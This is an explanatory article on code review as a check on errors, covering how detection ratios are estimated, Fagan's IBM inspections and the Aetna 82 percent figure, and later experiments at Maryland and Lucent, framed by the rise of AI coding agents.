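# Code review as a check on errors, and what AI coding agents are doing to it

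## What code review is and how its success is measured

Code review is the examination of a change to a program by someone or something other than its author, before the change becomes part of the shared code or shortly after. Many software companies treat it as routine, and some make it compulsory. Google describes it, in a book chapter on its own practice, as one of the few processes in which every engineer there must take part. The practice goes back to the formal inspections IBM introduced in the 1970s, and for most of its history both author and reviewer were people. Since 2025, coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks by themselves, often including submitting the finished change) have been writing code faster than people can read it, and companies have had to ask how useful human review was. To answer that, they need to know what share of errors review catches, which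 nobody can measure directly.

### One change, from author to user

Suppose an online shop gives free delivery on orders above 50 dollars, and its owners decide to include orders of exactly 50. A programmer changes "more than 50" to "50 or more" in the file that calculates the basket total. She also adds an automated test, a few lines of code that place a pretend order for 50 dollars and check that delivery is free. Then she submits the change for review, with a sentence or two on what it does and why. Most programmers call this package a pull request, though Meta calls it a diff.

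The reviewer, usually a colleague on the same team, compares the new lines with the old ones and comments on them. Suppose he remembers that the checkout page has its own copy of the delivery rule, which the author has not changed. A customer with a 50-dollar order would see free delivery in the basket but be charged for it at checkout. He also dislikes the name of a variable. The author fixes both and uploads a new version, and he approves it. At Google, at least one other engineer must approve every change. An owner of that part of the code and someone with a company qualification in the programming language's style must also approve it, though one person often fills all these roles. Google expects a first response within a working day and advises authors to keep a small change to about 200 lines.

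Automated tests run alongside the human review. Google runs many of them before the reviewer sees the change, so its review tool can send a faulty change straight back to the author. Once the tests pass and the reviewer approves, the author merges the change into the shared code (Meta says "lands"). The company later releases the new version to customers. A defect that passes every check and reaches customers is called an escaped defect. If it makes the running service fail, the company may record and investigate a production incident. The quickest remedy is often a revert, which is a new change that undoes the earlier one. Google's engineers can create a revert in seconds, but it still needs a review.

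AI systems can now fill any of these roles. A coding agent can write the change, and an AI reviewer (an AI system that comments on, approves or rejects code changes) can take the colleague's place. Independent review is review by someone who neither wrote the change nor instructed the agent that did. A programmer who tells an agent what to build and then reads the result is doing useful work, but her review is not independent. The no-review rate is the share of merged changes with no review on record. It means little unless the researchers explain whether they count reviews by an AI.

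Inspection is the formal kind of code review. Wiegers, in *Improving Quality Through Software Inspections*, describes teams of three to eight people with fixed roles, including a moderator, a recorder and a reader who paraphrases the code aloud. Everyone studies the code alone before a meeting of at most two hours. Inspections are slow, but they are much easier to study than a quick look by one colleague because the recorder writes down the defects.

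### Defects, and what else reviewers are for

Of the two comments on the delivery rule, the one about the forgotten checkout page reports a defect, a fault in the code that makes the program behave wrongly. The one about the variable name raises a maintainability issue. The program runs just as well with a bad name, but the next person to read the code will take longer. Counting the two together makes the total easy to manipulate. RIT, a university in New York State, warns software students in its course slides that a team can make many metrics look good by finding more or fewer cosmetic problems. Wiegers suspects that inspectors whose record is full of style remarks may have missed the actual errors.

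Google cares more about the second kind. Its chapter ranks checking correctness below making sure that other engineers can understand the code, now and as the codebase grows. *Critique*, a chapter by Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs on the company's review tool, names readability and maintainability as the main goal too. Review also spreads knowledge of the code around a team, teaches newcomers how experienced colleagues work, and provides accountability. In Bacchelli and Bird's *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, managers at Microsoft said that nobody should be able to change code in secret. A review that finds no defects may still have done all of this, so a count of defects only measures how well review works as a check on errors.

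### The unknown total

The usual measure of success at that narrower job is the detection ratio, which is the number of defects a check finds divided by the number present when it began. If a piece of code has 20 defects and the reviewer finds 12, the ratio is 0.6. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) could only approximate this ratio for 88 inspections at the telephone-equipment maker Lucent, because nobody ever knows exactly how many defects a piece of code contains.

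The obvious remedy is to wait for more defects to turn up, then divide the number the checks found by the total. Jones (2011) gives an example in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*: if developers found 90 defects before release and customers report another 10 in the 90 days after it, the developers removed 90 percent. That figure combines every check before release, so to isolate review, the developers must also log which check found each defect. The 82 percent that Michael Fagan reported for inspections at IBM similarly relies on defects discovered later.

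This method overestimates the share of defects that the check catches, because defects nobody has noticed yet are missing from the total. The sooner the counting stops, the larger the overestimate. Jones points out that a rival benchmarking group stops after 30 days and therefore gets better figures than his. If 20 more defects were found in the second year, his 90 percent would drop to 75. Porter and colleagues still thought waiting was the most accurate method available to them, but they were experimenting on a live project and had to spot a dangerously bad way of inspecting in time to stop it. They also expected difficulty distinguishing original mistakes from those introduced by later customer requests.

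A faster method is to plant defects. Mills proposed this for software testing in 1972, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001). If a reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted defects, her detection ratio is 75 percent, and the 30 real defects she also found suggest a real total of 40. This assumes that planted defects are as hard to find as real ones. Critics objected early on that they are much easier to find, which would again make the ratio too high. A more careful version uses real mistakes. For two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, researchers took four requirements documents and put back the 15 to 29 defects per document that people had made while writing them or had discovered later in development. These defects aren't artificial, but they include only those that somebody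 had already found.

### Estimating the total from two reviewers

The overlap between the defects that different reviewers find can be used to estimate the total number of defects, without waiting for more to surface or planting known ones. Biologists use this technique, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count how many in a second catch are marked.

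Say reviewer A finds 12 defects and reviewer B, working separately, finds 10, and 6 defects are on both lists. B has found 6 of A's 12, which is half. If B finds half of A's defects, then B presumably finds about half of all defects, and since B found 10 the total should be 20:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Between them the two found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects. Four remain, and the pair's detection ratio is 16/20, or 80 percent. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, reach the same formula through a table with one empty cell:

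| | B found it | B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A found it | 6 | 6 |
| A missed it | 4 | ? |

If the two reviewers work independently, B is equally likely to find a defect whether or not A found it. B found 6 of the 12 defects A found, so B should also have found half of the defects A missed. B found 4 of those, so the empty cell, for defects neither reviewer found, should also be 4.

Besides independence, the estimate assumes that all defects are equally hard to find, which is not true of real code. Suppose the program also held 20 defects so subtle that neither reviewer could find them. The two lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 20, but the true total would be 40, and the pair would have caught 40 percent of the defects instead of 80. Briand and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they tried six estimators on the NASA documents, where they knew the true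 totals. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors, none of the six estimators was good enough to use, by a standard that allowed an error of 20 percent either way.

Reviewers who look for different things cause the opposite error, because their lists overlap too little and the estimate comes out too high. At Lucent the inspectors often found entirely different defects, which made the denominator zero, and Porter and colleagues dropped the method. A correction by Chapman avoids the zero. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives the formula as (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the overlap. For A and B it gives 19.4. If they had shared no defects it would give 142, which would still be of little use for planning.

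El-Emam and Laitenberger are more hopeful because they use a less demanding test. They simulated 48,000 two-person inspections of documents with 30 defects each and judged the estimators mainly by whether they led to the right decision about inspecting again. Chapman's estimator did best. An estimate can be wrong and still lead to the right decision. Suppose inspectors have found 20 of 30 defects and their company requires them to find at least 57 percent. An estimate of 24 defects in total is a fifth too low, but the document still passes, as it should. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* reports a similar result for requirements documents from a university course, with defects that nobody had planted. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but they still helped in deciding whether to inspect again.

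Most everyday review produces no second list to compare. At Google, for example, most changes have exactly one reviewer. Researchers can still sort the review comments by subject. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 comments by hand, from 200 discussion threads in Microsoft's review tool, and found that 78 of them, or 14 percent, were about defects.

That figure doesn't take into account the total number of defects, so reviewers who catch nearly every defect and reviewers who catch hardly any could both produce it, depending on how much else they comment on. Sorting comments is therefore more useful for learning what reviewers talk about than what they miss. The count is probably also too low. Bacchelli and Bird sampled only threads with at least two comments, which excluded cases where a reviewer pointed out a mistake and the author fixed it without replying. Reviewers also told them that they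 talked to the author in person between 20 and 40 percent of the time, and defects raised in conversation leave no comment to sort. The count also depends on the judgement of whoever sorts the comments, since programmers can disagree about whether something is a defect or a matter of taste.

### How many defects escape

Users feel the defects that are left after every check. Let D be the number of defects that the author writes, r the share that review catches, and t the share of the rest that tests catch. Then

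escaped defects = D(1 − r)(1 − t)

Software engineers have long used this form. *Prioritization of Software Process Improvements* (Beckhaus, Karg and colleagues, 2009) sets out a version from COQUALMO, a model that predicts how many defects remain in a finished program. This version includes a third factor for tools that analyse code automatically. The model's figures for the share of defects removed came from a survey of experts, so it is a precedent for the formula but weak evidence for any particular value of r.

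Some invented numbers illustrate the formula. One author writes 20 defects per thousand lines. Review catches 60 percent of them, leaving 8, and tests catch half of those, leaving 4. A second author writes 10 defects per thousand lines but has no reviewer. The same tests catch half, leaving 5. The second author makes half as many errors but releases more defects, and would have to get down to 8 per thousand lines to match the first. The quality of released software depends on both the author and the checks, so a low error rate in the author, human or machine, does not by itself show that a company can do without the reviewer.

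The formula gives a rate, so the number of escaped defects also depends on how much code each author writes. If the second author writes three times as much as the first, 15 of the second author's defects escape for every 4 of the first's. The formula also leaves out defects introduced by repairs. In one of his worked cases, Jones supposes that 7 percent of repairs introduce a new defect, which would raise the two results to about 4.7 and 5.4 without changing their order.

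The value of t depends on which defects the reviewer leaves for the tests. Wiegers holds that inspections and tests tend to reveal different kinds of errors, which is the favourable case. But if the tests mostly catch the same defects as the reviewer, and find only a fifth of those he leaves, 6.4 defects per thousand lines would escape from the reviewed author, compared with 5 from the unreviewed one. Two checks that tend to miss the same defects catch far fewer together than their separate ratios suggest, whether the checkers are people, test suites or AI systems.

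D also depends on review. Google's chapter observes that authors take a little extra care when they know a colleague will read the change, and finish tests they would otherwise have put off. Detection ratios don't count the defects this care prevents. A company that drops its reviewers could lose that care as well as the reviewers' ability to catch defects.

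## 1972 to 1986: IBM's formal inspections and the first catch rates

Michael Fagan, who devised the formal inspection at IBM, began his career in hardware engineering. A mistake that reached silicon meant scrapping the faulty parts, correcting the design and remaking the batch, so the cost was obvious. Testing let too many mistakes through, so Fagan put together teams of engineers to read designs that had already passed their tests, and they found many more defects.

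In 1971 Fagan switched to software and managed work on part of an operating system. In *A History of Software Inspections*, Fagan (2002) recalls that repairing defects was estimated to take 30 to 80 percent of the total effort, and that nobody was tracking it. When he tried his hardware method on designs and code, people at IBM ridiculed him and told him to manage his project the way everyone else did. He carried on for three and a half years. His team varied the number of inspectors and their roles, measured the results, interviewed the people involved, and stopped only when further changes brought no improvement. An article in the software magazine Methods & Tools dates the practice from 1972, and Fagan published the method in 1976.

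### How an inspection worked

In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, Fagan places inspections at several points in a project. The two main ones are a design inspection, before anyone writes code, and a code inspection, after the code compiles cleanly but before anyone tests it. A good team has four people: the designer, who worked out how the program should operate; the coder, who turned that design into code; the tester, who will write or run the tests; and the moderator, a competent programmer who leads the inspection and preferably comes from an unrelated project.

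A design inspection starts with an overview, in which the designer explains the work to the others. Code inspections skip this because the team usually knows the design by then. Next, everyone prepares alone, studying the material with a ranking of the kinds of error that recent inspections found most often and a checklist of clues to those errors. One question on the code checklist is whether the program tests the correct condition. That question would apply to a shop's delivery rule that tests for "more than 50" instead of "50 or more".

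At the meeting, a reader paraphrases the material aloud, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once. Fagan usually gave this job to the coder. IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1978), a manual for customers, gives it to someone other than the author, because the author's interpretation might hide a mistake. When somebody spots an error, the moderator writes it down, classifies it by type and severity, and moves on. Nobody may look for solutions, because Fagan believed a team works best with one objective at a time. He also thought the meeting found far more errors than preparation did, but later experiments gave reason to doubt this.

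A session lasts at most two hours because teams find fewer errors after that, but they can hold a second one the same day after a break spent on other work. The moderator issues a written report within a day. The author then corrects every error in the report (the rework step), and the moderator checks the corrections in the follow-up. If the author changed more than five percent of the material, the team must inspect all of it again. Otherwise, the moderator decides whether to reinspect. For teams that don't yet have their own standards, the 1978 manual also suggests reinspecting material with more than 25 major errors per thousand statements.

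Fagan insisted that managers must not use inspection results to judge programmers. IBM had a practical reason to agree, because the inspectors would soon have their own work inspected. If errors counted against people, inspectors would be tempted to record fewer of them and play down the serious ones, making any detection ratio calculated from those records unreliable.

Fagan eventually dropped the checklists because many of their questions were about things automatic tools could find, and he wanted people to concentrate on errors that would otherwise appear in testing or in use.

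### What it cost

For systems programming, which means operating systems and similar software, Fagan gives rates for each step. People prepare for a code inspection at 125 statements an hour and get through 150 an hour in the meeting, and the author needs 16 hours of rework per thousand statements. (A statement is roughly a line of code, leaving out comments.) For a thousand statements and a team of four, that comes to

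4 × (1000/125 + 1000/150) + 16 ≈ 75 person-hours

Design inspections are slower. They cover 500 statements an hour in the overview, 100 in preparation and 130 in the meeting, and rework takes 20 hours.

| Person-hours per thousand statements, four people | Code | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | none | 8 |
| Preparation | 32 | 40 |
| Meeting | 27 | 31 |
| Rework | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 99 |

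Fagan gives a total of 90 to 100 person-hours per thousand statements for both design and code inspections. That matches the sum of the rates in his table for design, but is 15 to 25 hours too high for code. The follow-up has no rate in the table, so it may account for some of the gap, and he describes his figures as conservative. Even the lower total of 75 hours is about two working weeks of one person's time. The meeting alone takes 6.7 hours, or four sessions under the two-hour limit. At 75 hours per thousand statements, a change of 200 lines, the size Google recommends today, would take the team 15 person-hours.

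Business software was much quicker to inspect than operating systems. At the insurance company Aetna, people prepared for code inspections at 709 statements an hour and covered 539 an hour in the meeting. With four people, preparation and the meeting would take about 13 person-hours per thousand statements, compared with 59 for an operating system.

Fagan argued that inspections were worth the time they took because an error costs 10 to 100 times as much to correct in the second half of a project as in the first.

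### The operating-system sample

IBM tested the method on a component of a large operating system. Three programmers designed the component and 13 coded it. Fagan found that coding productivity was 23 percent higher with inspections, even after counting the time for inspections and rework. The design inspection saved 94 programmer-hours per thousand lines and the code inspection saved 51. IBM dropped a third inspection, held after the programmers had tested their own units of code, because it took 20 hours more per thousand lines than it saved.

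People may work harder just because they know researchers are watching them. To rule this out, Fagan waited until inspections had become routine, then drew a second sample at random from ordinary work and found a gain of 22 percent.

The 23 percent figure measures what formal inspections added to informal checking, because the earlier projects, according to IBM, used walk-throughs. In a walk-through, an author takes colleagues through the work in a less formal meeting, usually without a trained moderator or a checklist.

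To measure quality, IBM compared the inspected component with one it considered similar that had gone through walk-throughs. In equivalent testing between the end of unit testing and the system test, the inspected component had 38 percent fewer errors per thousand lines. The manual calls the study a controlled experiment, but IBM did not assign the work to the two methods at random, so a stronger team or an easier task could explain part of the difference.

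The 38 percent also describes the errors left over, so it can't be used to calculate the ratio of errors caught by the two methods. Suppose both components started with the same number of errors and the tests were equally good at revealing what remained. Inspections would have caught 69 percent of the errors if walk-throughs caught half, but about 50 percent if walk-throughs caught only a fifth.

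### Where the 82 percent comes from

The best-known figure comes from Aetna, an IBM customer. In June 1975 two programmers at its offices in Hartford, Connecticut, wrote a program of 4,439 statements in COBOL, a language for business software. They worked as usual except that three to five people inspected the design and then the code. Fagan lists the errors per thousand statements by the stage at which they came to light:

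| Stage | Errors per thousand statements |
|---|---|
| Design and code inspections together | 38 |
| Unit test and preparation for the acceptance test | 8 |
| Acceptance test | 0 |
| First six months of use | 0 |
| Total | 46 |

The inspections found 38 of the 46, which Fagan gives as 82 percent. He calls this percentage the error detection efficiency, another name for the detection ratio. Over the whole program, the inspections found roughly 170 of 204 errors.

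The result is good evidence that a small team could find a great many errors by reading a real program, which then ran for six months without a reported failure. It is much weaker evidence of the share of errors that inspections catch in general, because one program by two people cannot show how much that share varies between teams or between easy and difficult code. Fagan's source was also an IBM marketing newsletter, and IBM had little reason to feature a customer whose inspections had gone badly.

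The denominator includes only errors found by the end of those six months. If the program contained another 10 undetected errors per thousand statements, in functions that Aetna's staff rarely used, the ratio would fall from 82 to 68 percent.

The 82 percent also combines a design inspection and a code inspection, although people often cite it for code review. Fagan's table does not divide the 38 errors between the two. If each found 19, the code inspection caught 70 percent of the 27 errors that remained when it began. If the design inspection found 28 and the code inspection 10, the code inspection caught 56 percent of the remaining 18. Most modern code review has no design inspection before it, so these lower figures are the fairer comparison.

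The Aetna table also does not separate major errors from minor ones, so it is unclear how serious the errors were. Fagan defined an error as anything that makes the program malfunction or keeps it from producing the specified results, but his inspectors recorded lesser matters as well. The first item in his sample list is an introductory comment that needs expanding. IBM printed an example table of 348 errors from code inspections, and 89 of them, about a quarter, concern comments, introductory descriptions or maintainability.

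The claim that inspections saved programmer time at Aetna has a different weakness, because it rests on an estimate. The project took 46.5 programmer-days, 25 percent less than the 62 that an automatic estimating program had predicted, but no other team wrote the same program without inspections. If the prediction was a third too high, the inspections saved no time.

Fagan's paper gives a second, lower catch rate that far fewer people quote. In one systems-programming project, the design and code inspections together found about two thirds of all errors that the developers reported, so each inspection alone found less than that. The count of total errors ends even earlier than Aetna's, because it leaves out those that users found after release.

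### The Parts Returns System

In 1978, IBM added an appendix to its manual with fuller numbers from one of its own projects. Five people had written the Parts Returns System, a 6,271-line program that tracked parts engineers took out or returned. The appendix separates major errors from minor ones and gives the hours for each kind of inspection.

The inspections found 136 major errors, 42 in the designs and 94 in the code. Unit tests then found 41 errors, and the system test found 11. The team assumed that users would find another 6, for a total of 194, of which the inspections caught 70 percent. Users reported none in the first six months. Without the assumed 6, the inspections' share is 72 percent.

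By the same counts, the code inspections caught 94 of the 152 errors still in the program when they began (94 + 41 + 11 + the assumed 6), or 62 percent. This is probably the best early estimate of the share of errors caught by reading code alone, though it comes from a single project.

The inspectors also recorded 313 minor errors. Counting these would raise the inspections' total to 449 and the overall ratio from 70 to 89 percent, even though the number of serious errors found would be the same.

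The code inspections took 305 hours for 5,711 lines, excluding rework. That is 53 hours per thousand lines, close to the 59 that Fagan's rates imply for preparation and meetings. On average, each major error in the code took a little over three hours to find.

According to the report, inspections reduced the project's cost by 9 percent, but the saving falls to less than one percent when the time spent on the inspections is included. The team assumed that correcting an error takes one hour after an inspection, three hours in unit testing, seven in system testing and 20 once the program is in use. It also assumed that without inspections all 194 errors would have been found in the later stages, in the same proportions as before, and calculated a saving of 597 hours. That figure deducts the hour spent correcting each of the 136 errors found in inspections, but not the roughly 540 hours spent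 preparing for and holding the inspections. Including those hours reduces the saving to about 55 hours.

In the same report, IBM also compared the project with another, Project X, which had used walk-throughs instead of inspections. The two teams wrote code at almost the same rate, 153 lines per person-month with inspections and 155 without, so inspections seem to have saved about as much development time as they took. System testing and the pilot installation revealed 1.76 errors per thousand lines in the inspected program, about a fifth of the 8.7 in the other. As with the operating-system sample, these were different programs written by different teams.

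How much money inspections save depends heavily on what it costs to correct a defect late, and early industrial figures for that cost vary widely. The consulting firm Process Impact cites a large German company where a defect found in testing cost 14.5 times as much to correct as one found in an inspection, and a defect found by a customer cost 68 times as much. It also cites an IBM report in which an error cost 45 times as much after release as during design. If correcting a defect once the software was in use had taken 68 hours instead of 20, the Parts Returns team could have added 624 hours to its saving.

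The project also offers some evidence that inspection changes how people write code. Over about six weeks, the inspectors found fewer and fewer errors per thousand lines in each programmer's code. The error rate in unit tests also fell slightly, which suggests that the inspectors weren't just missing more errors because they were tired or bored. Programmers who submitted only one piece of code, late in the project, also made fewer errors, perhaps because they had learned from inspecting other people's work.

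### From a case to a rule

Fagan took up this point in a 1986 follow-up paper, which cites the IBM newsletter that first published the Parts Returns report. He wrote that inspection usually detects more defects than machine testing, at lower cost, and that there was some evidence that developers create fewer defects after their work has been inspected. Users in small and large organisations reported much better quality and lower development and maintenance costs. These reports come from organisations that had adopted inspections and had results to show, and companies that tried the method and gave it up were less likely to write about it.

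In 1976 Fagan warned that IBM's operating-system results "cannot be considered representative of every situation", and he presented the 82 percent as an observation of one application program. Later writers often left out the circumstances. In *Inspect Code*, a short blog post on Fagan's method, Yoakum (2019) applies the figure to software in general, writing that inspections can find up to 82 percent of the errors that come to light. The claim omits Aetna, the design inspection and the six-month limit. Textbooks also helped spread the method's reputation. O'Reilly's *Formal Inspections*, an extract from the programming handbook *Code Complete*, describes inspections as "extremely effective" and refers readers to the 1976 paper.

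Jeary, Phalp and colleagues (2011), in *Can using Fagan Inspections improve the quality of specification in 2011?*, summarise the literature as showing that the technique can reduce defects by 60 to 90 percent. They wanted to know why the industry had let the method become obsolete despite this evidence. One plausible reason is the time inspections take, 75 person-hours per thousand statements. Fagan gives another, which is that managers fear inspections will delay the release.

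The choice of figure matters because Fagan meant teams to use it to predict how many errors remained in their code. In his example, an inspection with an efficiency of 50 percent finds 10 errors, so the team should expect 10 more. A team that finds 10 and believes it catches 82 percent will expect only two more, and may decide that the code needs no further inspection or extra testing.

By 2002 Fagan was far more certain, writing that the process had been proven "beyond a shadow of a doubt" while he was at IBM. He attributed disappointing results elsewhere to companies that had carried it out incompletely or badly. He may often have been right, since many companies used the word "inspection" for something much looser. But if every poor result is blamed on poor execution, no result from industry can count against the method. Researchers had to vary the parts of the procedure one at a time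 to find out which ones mattered.

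## 1987 to 2009: Experiments on what makes reviewers find defects

The simplest part of an inspection to test separately is one person reading a program alone.

### Reading compared with testing

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) compared this kind of reading with two kinds of testing. A journal published the study in 1987. The participants were 42 students at the University of Maryland and 32 professionals at NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. The professionals wrote support software for satellites and had ten years' experience on average. The study used four small programs, the longest of them 365 lines, with 34 defects in all. The original programmers had made most of these mistakes.

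Each person used three methods, each on a different program. Code readers had the code and a description of what it should do, but could not run it. They worked out what each small piece did, combined the pieces into an account of the whole program, and compared that account with the description. Functional testers chose inputs from the description and ran the program without ever seeing the code. Structural testers read the code and wrote tests to execute every statement, then received the description and checked the results against it.

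The professionals did best by reading:

| Professionals | Defects found per program | Share of defects found | Defects found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code reading | 5.09 | about 60% | 3.33 |
| Functional testing | 4.47 | about 50% | 1.84 |
| Structural testing | 3.25 | about 39% | 1.82 |

(The shares follow from the overall average of 50 percent and the differences that Basili and Selby report between the methods.) The result surprised the professionals, who mostly used functional testing in their own work and thought it was the most effective method. The code readers were also at a disadvantage in the comparison, because the programs had no comments. A reader who spots a defect knows which line is wrong, while a tester who sees a wrong result still has to look for the cause.

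The Software Engineering Laboratory ran the experiment and concluded in *A comparison of software verification techniques* that code reading detects the most errors at the lowest cost. The students' results don't support such a general claim. The 29 students in the first group found about as many defects by reading as by functional testing, and no method was clearly better among the 13 in the second group. An earlier experiment by Hetzel had found reading inferior to testing. Basili and Selby point out that Hetzel's readers used a different technique, so the way people read may matter as much as whether they read.

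Readers and testers also found different defects. Across all 74 people, readers found 47 percent of the defects in how one part of a program uses another, compared with 31 percent for functional testers and 25 percent for structural testers. Functional testers found 67 percent of the defects that send a program down the wrong path, such as a delivery rule with the wrong condition, compared with 43 percent for readers. If a company does both, its tests will catch some of the defects its reviewers tend to miss.

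On average, the professionals believed they had found 75 percent of the defects, but they had found 50 percent. Code readers' estimates had a correlation of 0.79 with their results (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship), while functional testers' estimates had no relation to their results.

Individual reviewers found between zero and eight of the defects in a program. The eight most expert professionals averaged 5.0, compared with 4.2 for the intermediate group and 3.9 for the juniors. But years of experience alone correlated only weakly (0.22) with the number of defects found.

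### Whether inspectors need to meet

These readers worked alone, while Fagan believed that a team found most of its errors in the meeting. Lawrence Votta of Bell Laboratories examined that belief in his 1993 paper *Does Every Inspection Need a Meeting?* He found that in a set of industrial design inspections, about 5 percent of the defects were first noticed in the meeting. Watts Humphrey had put the share at about 25 percent in a 1989 book on managing software development.

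Porter and colleagues, who cite both figures, also describe an experiment in which graduate students inspected requirements documents. The students' meetings added about as little as Votta's. Students also sometimes didn't tell the group about defects they had found while preparing, and these losses cancelled out the gains.

At Lucent, however, reviewers first found 30 percent of the defects in the meeting. Porter and colleagues give possible reasons why this figure differs from Votta's: Votta studied designs instead of code, design teams are larger and so find more defects before the meeting, and people may prepare more carefully for a design inspection because design mistakes do more damage.

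Even 30 percent would not prove that inspectors need to meet. At a Lucent meeting, one reviewer paraphrased the code aloud, so everyone went through it a second time. They might have found the same defects by spending those hours rereading it alone. Every inspection at Lucent included a meeting, so we cannot tell from the data whether rereading alone would have worked as well. The data do contradict Fagan's belief that reviewers find most defects during the discussion.

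### The Lucent experiment

A typical release of the software for Lucent's 5ESS telephone switch required about 1,500 inspections, each with four, five or more participants, and finding a time when they could all meet delayed the work. This gave Lucent a reason to experiment. Porter and colleagues wanted to know whether smaller teams would find fewer defects, and whether two separate teams would find more than a single team would.

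They ran the experiment from June 1994 to December 1995 on a live project, a compiler that eventually contained more than 55,000 new lines of code. A compiler translates human-written code into a form that a computer can execute. The reviewers were the six developers on the project and five from elsewhere in the company. All had worked at the company for at least five years and had some training in inspection, but few were experienced in C++, the project's programming language.

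Harvey Siy, then a doctoral student, joined the team to run the experiment. Whenever a unit of code was ready, usually about 300 lines, he randomly chose the reviewers and the review arrangement. Each team had one, two or four reviewers, not counting the code's author. In some cases a second team of the same size inspected the same code, either after the author had corrected the defects the first team found or before the author was allowed to correct them. Siy attended 125 of the 130 meetings to check the records. While preparing, reviewers had no checklists or special roles, and they were expected to find defects as well as get to know the code.

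Early in 1995 the researchers dropped three arrangements that performed poorly or took too long, which left very uneven numbers:

| Reviewers per team | One team | Two teams, corrections in between | Two teams, no corrections in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| 2 | 26 | 4 | 15 |
| 4 | 13 | none | none |

The median inspection found 12 defects per thousand lines. Two reviewers did as well as Lucent's standard four. Splitting reviewers into two teams made no difference either. Two reviewers working separately found as many defects as two working together, and two pairs found as many as a team of four. Correcting the code after the first team's review and before the second's did not clearly help.

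The paper's abstract reports no significant effect on detection, but the results section shows that single reviewers found fewer defects than teams of two or four. This comparison matters most for modern code review, where one reviewer is common, but it is based on seven inspections.

The arrangements differed more in delay than in defect detection. The median time from the request for an inspection to the end of the meeting was about 10 working days for most arrangements, but 20 when two pairs of reviewers inspected the code in turn and the author corrected it in between, though only four inspections were done that way. Authors disliked making corrections between teams because they normally saved corrections for quiet periods, and they felt they were doing the work twice.

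Preparation and meetings took a median of 22 person-hours per thousand lines, while Fagan's rates imply 59 for a team of four inspecting an operating system. Inspections with more reviewers took significantly more hours, so using two reviewers instead of four would have saved Lucent a good deal of work with no visible drop in the number of defects found.

Strangely, teams of four reviewers did no better than teams of two. Each person on a team of four found about as many defects while preparing as each person on a team of two, and in at least half of the inspections no two reviewers reported the same defect, so the larger teams should have brought about twice as many defect reports to the meeting. Porter and colleagues found that larger teams rejected more of their members' reports at the meeting, and suspect that some of the rejected reports were correct.

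Alternatively, the experiment may have been too small to show the difference. Simulations the researchers ran beforehand suggested that five inspections per arrangement could reveal a difference of 7.5 percentage points in the share of defects found. But the simulated code averaged at least 53 defects per thousand lines. The real code had far fewer, unless Lucent's reviewers were missing more than three quarters of the defects, and chance affects the count more when each unit has fewer defects. The finding of no significant effect therefore doesn't rule out a moderate one.

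Porter and colleagues had no reliable detection ratio, so they compared the arrangements by defects found per thousand lines. They relied on random assignment to give each arrangement equally faulty code. This is a reasonable way to rank the arrangements.

### How many reports were false

At Lucent, the programmers who wrote the code recorded what they did about each issue after the meeting. Only 18 percent of the issues led them to correct a real defect. Another 60 percent led to changes in style or readability, and the remaining 22 percent required no change.

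The lists that reviewers brought to the meeting were worse, as only 13 percent of the issues on them were real defects. Participants threw out about a quarter of each reviewer's list at the meeting. Filtering out bad reports is therefore another reason to meet, besides finding new defects, although the code's author could do much of the filtering alone. Porter and colleagues thought automatic tools or fixed standards could handle many of the style issues, which often came from reviewers disagreeing about conventions.

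As the project went on, reviewers found fewer real defects but raised as many issues as before. Either the code's authors had learned to avoid real defects but not the other things reviewers complained about, or the reviewers had become worse at telling real defects from other issues. Counting review comments would not have revealed the change.

### Who reads, and what they read

The arrangements explained little, but the number of defects still varied widely between inspections. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, went back to the same 88 inspections to find out why. They built a statistical model that predicts the number of defects found from the size of the code, the part of the compiler it belonged to, and which reviewers took part. Then they added the features of the original experiment to see whether these improved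 the prediction. Their figures imply the following division:

| Factor | Share of the variation in defects found |
|---|---|
| Presence of two particular reviewers, B and F | 18% |
| Size of the code | 16% |
| Part of the compiler | 12% |
| Team size, number of teams and corrections in between, together | 2% |
| Unexplained | 52% |

Porter and colleagues concluded that reorganising inspections would achieve little and that researchers should look for better ways to read code.

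The effects of the code itself are weaker evidence about reviewing than they seem. Reviewers will find more defects in a larger unit even if they are no better at reading it, because it has more to find. Differences between parts of the compiler are also hard to interpret, because different authors wrote different parts at different times. A low count could mean easy code, a careful author or a later stage of the project.

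The effect of the reviewers is more informative because Siy chose them at random. Two of the eleven regular reviewers made a large difference to the result. Some of this may be luck, since the researchers picked out these two after looking at the data. But the reviewers also differed widely in what they reported. Reviewers H and I raised few issues of any kind. J and K raised many, most of which were rejected at the meeting. E and G mostly reported matters of style. F, one of the compiler's own developers, found almost as many real defects as style issues, which was unusual for that team.

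By chance, F was never the only reviewer in an inspection. Single reviewers may therefore have done poorly partly because the sample of seven lacked one strong reader. Team size has no significant effect once the model accounts for the code and the reviewers. This doesn't show that single reviewers do as well as larger teams, because in most of the inspections the model counts as one-person teams, a second person reviewed the same code separately. The experiment leaves it uncertain how much a company loses by using one reviewer instead of two.

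### How fast and how much at once

Lucent's reviewers could prepare for as long as they liked, and those who took longer found slightly more defects (a correlation of 0.26). Porter and colleagues left preparation time out of their model because long preparation can be a result of finding defects as well as a cause. A reviewer who finds many defects needs more time to study them and write them down. The same problem affects most evidence on reading speed.

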